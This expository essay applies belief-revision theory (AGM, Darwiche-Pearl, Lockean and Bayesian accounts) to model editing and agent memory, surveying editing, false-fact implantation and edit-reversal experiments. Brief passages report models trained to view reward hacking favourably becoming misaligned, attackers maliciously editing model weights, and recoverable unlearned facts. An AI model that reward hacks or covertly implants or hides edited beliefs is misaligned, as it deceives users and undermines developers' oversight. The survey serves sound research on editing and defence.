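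Earlier tests overstated how well edits worked. They fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others, and they ignored anything after the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let a model finish its answer about April Fools' Day, it gave "April 1st" but then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that stopped after the first two words would have counted this as correct. Some other continuations only repeated the right answer or added irrelevant remarks, which is a fault in a chatbot but weak evidence that the model rejects the fact.

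Paraphrases reduced success further, although extensionality requires no drop. Across three models, average success on the CounterFact benchmark fell from 55.7% with the original wording to 28.3% with a paraphrase. On the new benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from ordinary quiz questions, it fell only from 38.9% to 35.1%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edit teaches a model a fact or only links a name to a word. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, they applied nine locate-and-edit methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then asked it to complete sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On their version of CounterFact, the model gave the new answer ("English" in this example) in 67% to 77% of cases, depending on the method. They also tried editing the model with the negated sentence, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English".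 When asked what her mother language *is*, the model then said "English" in 76% to 86% of cases, so an attempt to revise by ¬p usually made it assert p.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that every method collapses on all four datasets is too strong. On one dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, Llama gave the new answer after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases. The ordinary success rate there was also lower, at 65% to 78%, but the edited model clearly responded differently to a sentence and its negation.

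True-or-false questions avoid the awkwardness of asking a model to complete a sentence that ends in "not". After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of the CounterFact questions, but it classified only 37.3% of the same new facts correctly when they were presented as true-or-false statements. A model that gives a fact as the answer to one question and labels it false in another does not satisfy Consistency in any useful sense.

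### Whether other beliefs stay the same

A single edit seems to do little damage to unrelated beliefs. Yang and colleagues found consistently good locality scores after one edit, but those scores may not measure what the postulates require. The usual test compares the edited model's answer with an answer that annotators marked as correct, whereas Inclusion and Vacuity compare the reasoner's beliefs before and after a change, whether or not they are true. If a model gave the wrong date for a London clock tower before an edit about Darrieux, it should give the same wrong date afterwards.

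Liu and colleagues (2026) checked how often this matters by putting 2,000 questions from the locality test of ZsRE, a standard benchmark, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before editing it. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference answers. Even when they did, the wording matched exactly in only 0.5% of cases, because "MIT", for example, is not an exact match for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit instead, which requires no reference answer and is much closer to what the postulates describe.

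Strict vacuity is harder to find in these benchmarks because most edit requests replace an existing answer. Training on synthetic documents provides a better comparison, and it shows that expansion is easier than revision for weights too. Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that this training steers a model predictably when it inserts new associations but has unpredictable effects when it overrides old ones.

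### Whether the consequences follow

The benchmarks MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2023) made it standard to test the consequences of an edit, and edited models often got them wrong. Some of the failures are on questions that need only one step of reasoning. In an example from *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023), an edit makes Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love". The edited model gives the song's title when asked what Carmichael wrote, but still gives Ed Cobb, the real songwriter, when asked who wrote the song. The same kind of failure occurred with a method that puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. With that method, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to nearly half of a thousand reversed questions and the original answer to most of the rest.

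Slocum and colleagues tested more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Then they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. Models trained on synthetic documents and models given the false fact in a prompt usually worked from the false temperature. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a more recent locate-and-edit method, mostly did not.

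The prompted models, however, gave up the belief when challenged. When the testers told a model to doubt what it had been taught, or had a second model argue with it for four turns, only the belief instilled by training on synthetic documents usually persisted. Longer reasoning also had little effect on that belief. Qwen3-32B, trained on the cake documents, recalled that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

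Even this method was less effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. One could describe this as entrenchment, since the beliefs that explain the most were the hardest to replace. The edit did not fully satisfy the Success postulate, but that may be desirable. Hase and colleagues point out that developers want a model to accept their corrections and resist false ones from other people, and a method that could implant any claim would be as useful to an attacker as to a developer.

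A belief can also pass these behavioural tests and still lack an important consequence. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that described reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable, and the models then spoke of it favourably. The documents were meant to keep the models from becoming misaligned in other ways when later training taught them to reward hack, but the models became misaligned anyway. Telling them during that later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the wider misalignment.

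For an agent with a memory store, the most useful method might be one that makes a model treat its notes as beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by training a model on synthetic documents while the prompt states the fact they assume. The model should then learn to believe whatever is in its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still gave up the resulting beliefs when someone argued against them over several turns, more than it did beliefs from ordinary synthetic documents.

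### Whether the old fact is gone

Under the Levi identity, a reasoner gives up whatever conflicts with a new fact before adding it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and MEMIT skip this step. They looked for a single set of positions in the edited weights whose removal would undo many different edits. They trained this "mask" on 3,000 facts and tested it on 1,700 others, using three models. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited layer's weights made the models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of the test facts. Applying the mask during editing instead reduced the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%.

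Their explanation is that the edit sends an exaggerated signal through the network, and later layers attend to it so strongly that they don't retrieve the old fact, which is still there. This would explain why edits rarely affect related facts, since the new answer blocks the old one only where the signal appears. On this account, undoing an edit also resembles liberation, because the old belief returns once nothing blocks it.

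The usual edit request always names a new object, so it can't ask for contraction, which removes a belief without replacing it. The nearest operation is unlearning, where developers try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model. To satisfy Success for contraction, a model that has to forget Ana's address must also be unable to work it out from her employer and her walk to work. Relevance would be harder to test, because it requires a list of what the model had stored. None of the editing experiments described here tests contraction in this sense. Holmov and colleagues' result suggests that if developers try to unlearn a fact by editing in a harmless answer, the original may be easy to recover.

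### Undoing an edit

A developer who kept the original weights, or the change Δ, can undo a single edit exactly. Someone who suspects that an attacker has edited a model may have neither. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that they could often undo an edit using only the edited weights. They split the edited matrix into a sum of simple components, ordered by size, and delete the largest. An edit tends to dominate these components because it has to be strong to override the old answer.

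They tried this on 310 single edits made with ROME. The table shows each model's best result, where success means the model predicts the same next word as before the edit.

| Model | Original answer restored |
|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% |

The method removed edits more reliably than it restored the old answers. With Llama-3-8B, the edited answer remained in only about 6% of cases, so in many of the others the model must have output neither the old answer nor the edited one.

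Deleting the largest components also removes edits that someone wanted to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues therefore shrink only selected entries within those components in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026). They made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 of them. When they used ROME to edit Llama-3-8B on CounterFact, the model returned to its original answer for 76% of the edits they tried to reverse, and 84% of the other edits stayed in place. With MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers, the figures were 59% and 55%.

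Jiang and colleagues also tried editing the 50 facts back with AlphaEdit. In both of these cases, AlphaEdit reversed as many edits as the new method and preserved more of the other edits. But on ZsRE, the new method usually preserved more.

Editing a fact back is the closest these experiments come to testing Recovery, but Recovery starts from a contraction, whereas here the model first acquires a false answer. Recovery also requires *every* original belief to return, and these tests check only the edited facts. A proper test would make a model give up a belief, teach it the same belief again, and compare its answers on everything that used to depend on it. A poor score would not necessarily be bad, since some of those beliefs should stay lost, as in the Cleopatra case. After a malicious edit, a developer needs to return the model to its earlier state, and Recovery is neither necessary nor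 sufficient for that.

### Many edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so a model that relies on editing must still work after many edits. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to each of three models. Averaged across the editing methods, the models then answered about 9% of the edited questions correctly. ROME, which had done well with single edits, fell to 0.1%. The best method, a restricted form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%.

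The edits also changed unrelated beliefs, with an average locality score of 21.3%. GRACE scored 100% because it stores edits in a separate module, but it answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches and rechecked the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored high initially but lost most of that score as later batches were added.

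Because the questions were mostly unrelated, these results are better evidence about Vacuity than about the postulates for repeated revision. An agent that learns who married Grete Stern has no reason to forget who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The results also depended on how the edits were grouped. In a comparison using Llama-3-8B, MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once and the fine-tuning method did best when it made them one at a time, but neither reached 30%.

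Darwiche and Pearl's postulates are more specific, and these experiments don't test them. DP2 would be easy to check. A tester could edit one copy of a model to say that Ana lives in Denver and then that she lives in Boston, assuming she has only one home. A second copy would receive only the Boston edit. DP2 requires the two copies to agree on every question afterwards. If edits leave old answers in place underneath new ones, as Holmov and colleagues found, the first copy may still have Denver in its weights, and undoing the Boston edit could bring that answer back.

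## Whether the postulates bind an agent at all

If the two copies of the model disagreed after their edits, they would violate DP2. Whether that is a fault depends on why anyone should obey DP2. The epistemologist John Pollock distinguishes a "postulational approach", which proposes general principles of belief revision directly, from a "derivational approach", which derives them from a more basic theory of knowledge. AGM is the best-known example of the first, though its defenders have usually justified the postulates by arguing that information is valuable and a reasoner should not lose it needlessly.

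### Minimal change

Gärdenfors called this reason the criterion of informational economy, by which a reasoner should give up as few beliefs as possible. The idea suits an agent's memory, since each fact took someone effort to supply and the agent may be unable to get it again. But Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that the AGM theory does not follow this criterion, although the theory's founders and many later researchers, including Rott, said it did.

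When there is a conflict, the six basic postulates permit a reasoner to forget everything except the new sentence. Rott proves that for belief sets, also requiring the smallest possible change excludes nothing, if one change counts as smaller than another when the beliefs it alters are some, but not all, of those the other alters. Suppose an agent believes that Ana does not live in Boston (¬b) and that her birthday is 3 May (u), and it then learns b. A careful agent keeps u and a forgetful one loses it. But the careful agent also gains b∧u, which was not in the original set and which the forgetful agent lacks. Each has changed a belief that the other left alone, so neither change is smaller. The same is true of any two different results, because if one contains a sentence x and the other does not, the first has gained b∧x and the second has lost ¬b∨x.

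The problem disappears for belief bases. Starting from {¬b, u}, the careful agent ends with {b, u} and the forgetful one with {b}. The forgetful agent makes the same changes and also drops u, so its change is larger. However, an agent that always made the smallest change could not suspend judgement between two equally doubtful notes, which Relevance allows. Relevance also has a better justification than economy. A reason to give up a sentence is a reason to doubt only the entries that help to imply it.

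For belief sets, even all eight AGM postulates do not guarantee that an agent's old beliefs affect how it resolves a conflict with new information. *Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann, 1994) adds a ninth postulate, under which the revised beliefs depend only on the new sentence whenever that sentence contradicts the old beliefs. Two agents with completely different beliefs would then end up with the same ones if they both learned the same sentence and it contradicted what each believed. Freund and Lehmann show that this postulate is compatible with the other eight and defend it as the right addition, though they admit that it conflicts to some degree with retaining as many beliefs as possible.

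Rott's second target is the maxim that a reasoner should give up its least entrenched beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that Ana is coming to dinner and Ben is not. It is most sure that Ben never comes without Ana, less sure that he is staying away, and least sure that she is coming. It also believes that they are not both coming, but only because it thinks Ben isn't. Then it learns that Ben is coming. "Ana is coming" and "they are not both coming" together imply that he is not, so it must give up one of them. "Ana is coming" is less entrenched, but the AGM rule keeps it because Ben never comes without her. This is clearly the right answer, so the maxim is wrong as a general rule. It does hold when the new sentence is equivalent to the claim that the two beliefs are not both true.

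Even if only true beliefs are worth saving, revision still loses some of them. Rott proves that this happens whenever a reasoner corrects a false belief, unless the reasoner ends up believing every truth. Suppose Ana does live in Boston and, unknown to the agent, Ben owns a dog. While the agent wrongly believed ¬b, its belief set contained the true belief "if Ana lives in Boston, Ben owns a dog", which the correction removes. This loss is unimportant, which is a reason not to measure information by counting the members of a belief set.

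Rott concludes that the AGM theory is about coherence. It requires beliefs to be consistent and closed under logical consequence, and it requires choices between them to fit a single ordering. This leaves open why coherence matters. The most developed answer comes from probability theory, but it does not support all the postulates.

### Belief as high probability

According to the Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named, a reasoner should believe a sentence if and only if its probability reaches some threshold t, such as 0.95. When the reasoner learns a sentence e, it updates by conditioning, so the new probability of any sentence x is the old probability of x given e.

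Such beliefs can be inconsistent. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, one of a hundred tickets will win, so each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. A reasoner with a threshold of 0.95 believes that each ticket will lose, and also believes that one will win. In the similar preface paradox, an author believes each statement in a book, but also believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. At the same 0.95 threshold, an agent with 500 independent notes, each 99% likely to be true, believes each note and also believes that at least one is false.

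But a threshold does exclude inconsistencies among a few sentences. The probabilities of s and ¬s add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed a half. More generally, if n sentences cannot all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.95, each believed sentence has at most a 5% chance of being false, so it takes at least twenty of them to produce an inconsistency. This justifies requiring consistency among the few notes that an agent combines to answer a question, but not deleting one of the 500 notes merely because the agent knows that it makes mistakes.

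Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, worked out exactly which of the six basic postulates this method satisfies.

| Postulate | Revision with a threshold below 1 |
|---|---|
| Success | always holds |
| Inclusion | always holds |
| Extensionality | always holds |
| Closure | can fail |
| Consistency | can fail |
| Vacuity | can fail, even if the beliefs are closed and consistent before and after |

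With a threshold of exactly 1, all six postulates hold. Inclusion holds even though learning e can make x probable without implying it, because the conditional e→x is always at least as probable as x given e. So if the reasoner believes x after learning e, it already believed e→x, and x follows from that belief together with e.

The counterexample to Vacuity uses an urn containing four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. Someone draws an object at random. With a threshold of 0.85, the reasoner's only belief, apart from logical truths, is that if the object is red, it is a circle. This belief has a probability of 0.9, because only the red square would make it false. The reasoner then learns that the object is red. This contradicts nothing it believed, so Vacuity requires it to keep the conditional and conclude that the object is a circle. But only two of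 the three red objects are circles, so the conditional's probability falls to two thirds and the threshold reasoner stops believing it.

Shear and Fitelson prove that, for closed and consistent beliefs, Vacuity can fail only if the threshold is above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. At or below that threshold, all six postulates hold as long as the beliefs are still closed and consistent after the revision. A low threshold does not guarantee that they will be. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.7 that Ana lives in Seattle and 0.1 each that she lives in Boston, Denver or Lisbon. When it learns that she does not live in Seattle, it raises the probability of each other city to one third. It then believes that she is not in Boston, that she is not in Denver and that she is not in Lisbon, although she must be in one of them.

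If a true belief brings a gain of r and a false one a loss of w, the threshold with the best expected result is w/(r + w). This is at most 0.618 when the loss is no more than about 1.6 times the gain. For wrong payment addresses, the loss is far greater than that. If acting on one loses nineteen times what a correct one saves, the threshold should be 0.95, and Vacuity may fail. Shear and Fitelson describe AGM as more risk-seeking than threshold revision, because whenever the two methods differ over Vacuity, AGM keeps or adds beliefs that threshold revision does not.

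In the case of the cyclist with the broken leg, an agent that obeys Vacuity keeps its old note about the daily commute because the injury doesn't contradict it. But the injury makes the commute improbable, and that is enough reason to stop relying on the note. An agent should treat Vacuity as a default that evidence against an entry can override, even without a logical conflict.

Some philosophers have tried to bring AGM and threshold theories closer together. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) considers five principles about learning something compatible with what one believes. AGM satisfies all five, but threshold theories satisfy only the one that forbids reversing a belief on discovering something one already believed, and only if the threshold is above about 0.62. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) studies threshold beliefs that are deductively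 closed. They are closed if the reasoner believes every conjunction of its beliefs, because anything that follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief.

Hannes Leitgeb goes further and requires a belief's probability to stay high when the reasoner learns anything compatible with its beliefs. According to *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), Leitgeb's approach can make conditioning agree with AGM, but only if the threshold for belief can shift during the revision. It is unclear why that shift would be rational for someone who did not already accept the AGM postulates. The approach therefore shows that a reasoner can obey both conditioning and AGM, but gives no independent reason to obey AGM.

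### Bayesian updating as the standard

Hase and colleagues judged edited models by Bayesian updating instead of AGM. They point out that AGM deals only with full belief, and that its many extensions have not produced an accepted rule for choosing which beliefs to give up. Bayesian theory covers degrees of belief and is more widely accepted. The standard argument for it is that Bayesian reasoners can systematically do better than others in prediction games, such as betting on future events.

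Hofweber and colleagues cite a different argument, from James Joyce, about accuracy. Suppose a reasoner gives p a probability of 0.8 and ¬p a probability of 0.4, though the two should add up to 1. One can score the error by squaring each number's distance from the sentence's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) and adding the squares.

| Probabilities of p and ¬p | Error if p is true | Error if p is false |
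|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The coherent pair does better whether or not p is true. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent rival that beats it in this way. This gives coherence a basis in truth, which informational economy could not provide. But Joyce's result applies to probabilities at a single time, so it does not show that full beliefs should be closed or that an agent should restore old beliefs.

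Unlike a Bayesian reasoner, a memory of plain sentences cannot adjust its confidence in response to weak evidence. If a receptionist searches twice for Ana's dental insurance and finds nothing, each failed search makes it less likely that she has any. The base can record both searches, but it can only keep or drop the belief that she is insured. It also cannot measure how the risk of error grows when an agent combines many notes.

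In return, it doesn't require numbers that nobody knows. A full set of probabilities for forty yes-or-no facts contains over a trillion numbers, unless the designer assumes that many of the facts are independent. Even a single probability can be hard to find. In an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should affect how likely one thinks it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

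Plain sentences are also easier to retract than probabilities. Conditioning on "Ana lives in Boston" raises its probability to 1, and no later conditioning can lower it. The probability of anything given that she does not live there is then undefined. Other updating methods leave the evidence uncertain, but a request to forget something is not evidence. Shear and Fitelson leave a Bayesian version of contraction to future work. A designer who used Bayesian updating as the only standard would therefore have no settled rule for the delete command.

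The two approaches are closer on the difference between correcting a mistake and recording a change. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) presents results supporting the view that conditioning is the probabilistic version of revision and a method called imaging is the probabilistic version of update. In the earlier example, suppose it is equally likely that only the book or only the magazine is on the table. If someone reports seeing the book there, conditioning rules out the magazine. If a robot puts the book there, imaging moves the probability of "only the magazine" to the most similar situation with the book on the table, which is the one where both are there. The magazine therefore still has a 50% chance of being on the table.

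### Rules that no system can fully obey

Bayesian updating is also intractable in general, so choosing it over AGM would not make perfect compliance possible. Checking consistency is hard even in formal logic, and in ordinary language people also disagree about what follows from what. Hase and colleagues found the claim "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" in a dataset used for editing. Whether it conflicts with a set of household accounts depends on whether someone with $20 left at the end of the month counts as living that way. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about whether an agent's notes are consistent without either making a logical mistake.

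Even if an agent cannot have a duty to do the impossible, a rule can still rank systems that fall short of it. Suppose an agent has the notes "Ana works full time", "full-time staff have dental insurance" and "people with dental insurance get free check-ups", and a user asks it to stop believing that Ana's check-up is free. A program that looks only one inference ahead finds nothing to remove. One that looks two inferences ahead finds the derivation and removes a note it depends on. The second program can derive everything the first can, so it comes closer to satisfying Success.

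Work on resource-bounded revision makes such comparisons systematic. According to Almeida and Casals, a 2001 study by Chopra and colleagues treats approximation as a deliberate response to limited computation. It defines families of approximate operators and analyses which AGM postulates each one gives up. The study left building the proposed system to future work.

Systems are easy to rank on a single postulate, but two postulates can give different rankings. A program that deletes the entire store satisfies Success and violates Relevance, while a program that deletes nothing satisfies Relevance and violates Success. Which program is better depends on which error is worse. If a user wants a medical fact removed, leaving a related inference in the store is worse than also deleting the user's birthday. After an ordinary correction, losing the birthday may be worse.

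Partial compliance can also introduce new errors. For example, when StateGraph followed links between notes without checking for other support, it withdrew more sound beliefs than when it followed no links, though its overall score was higher. A designer therefore has to test the whole system rather than assume that each step towards the ideal is harmless.

Keeping its memory coherent also takes effort that an agent needs for other tasks. Hase and colleagues note that people who make one puzzling observation don't stop to work out all its consequences, and that they are rational not to. An agent can reasonably check a payment address thoroughly but leave two conflicting notes about favourite colours as they are until somebody asks.

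### Whether an agent has beliefs to revise

Applying the postulates to an agent assumes that the agent is subject to norms of rationality. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. Something irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, breaks these norms, while something arational, such as a toaster, is not subject to them. Being a source of facts is not enough to make something subject to the norms, since people can learn facts from a dictionary even though it does not believe them.

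The account mentioned in the discussion of editing exempts models trained only to predict text from norms of consistency, but not models trained further for truthfulness. One reason for the exemption is that the training data contains contradictions, so a model that reproduces them may be doing what its training rewards. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs should not contain any.

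Hofweber and colleagues apply only norms about beliefs held at one time, even to models trained for truthfulness. They do not think rules for changing beliefs, such as Bayesian updating, apply to present language models, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. When a developer edits a model's weights, the model is not responding to a reason, though the norms they do apply still require the resulting state to be coherent. On this view, DP2 describes something a developer might want from an editing method, and a model that violates it has not reasoned badly.

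The case for applying rules of revision to an agent with a memory outside the model is stronger than the case for applying them to the model's weights. A directory of notes has no beliefs and, like a dictionary, is neither rational nor irrational. But an agent that writes a note in response to a message, and later acts on it, is doing something much closer to revising a belief. The message is its evidence, and the note meets the condition that Hofweber and colleagues set for belief, because its purpose is to be true. If the agent has stored the wrong address for Ana, the note is defective for that reason alone, however well it predicts text.

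Someone who denies that such an agent has beliefs can still accept the rules as requirements on its designer. Hase and colleagues observe that if a language model is more like a database, any inconsistency in it is the fault of the people who built it. They would then be to blame when the agent pays a stranger, but the store should satisfy the same conditions. The exception is a log of what people said, which can correctly contain both "Ana said she lives in Seattle" and "Ben said Ana lives in Boston", because each entry is true if the person said it.

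### What the postulates leave unspecified

The difference between a log and a set of beliefs illustrates a more general problem. In *Belief Revision: A Critique*, Friedman and Halpern argue that nobody can judge whether a postulate is reasonable without first describing the agent's state and the status of its observations. AGM doesn't specify either the state or the status of observations in enough detail.

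Whether DP2 is consistent with AGM depends on how the agent's state is described. Freund and Lehmann proved that the two are inconsistent, although Darwiche and Pearl had given an example that seemed to satisfy both. The proof treats revision as an operation on belief sets alone. Revising any belief set by a contradiction gives the same inconsistent set, so if the agent then revises by a logical truth, the result cannot depend on its original beliefs. But DP2 requires the result to be the same as if the agent had never revised by the contradiction, which means the agent should get its original beliefs back. This is possible only if all agents started with the same beliefs. The proof fails if the agent's state also includes an ordering, because two states with the same beliefs can then lead to different results. Friedman and Halpern conclude that both sides were right, but about different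 kinds of state.

Observations need the same care, because seeing something is often not enough to accept what it suggests. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster, drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. The scientist will probably not abandon the theory after one trial.

They describe two ways to fill the gap. In the first, observations are known to be true. Success then holds, but an agent can never observe p and later observe ¬p, so postulates about such sequences never apply. In the second, the agent weighs each observation against its existing beliefs and may reject it, so Success fails. A store that records what someone said separately from what the agent believes, as suggested earlier, combines the two, because the agent knows the statement was made but weighs its content against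 its existing beliefs.

The arrival of a message can be informative in itself, but revision assumes that an observation of p carries no information except that the agent should believe p. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* gives the example of a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston and could infer from this that Nepal has cable television. Similarly, an agent that receives an email from Ana's old work account has some evidence that she still works there, whatever the email says.
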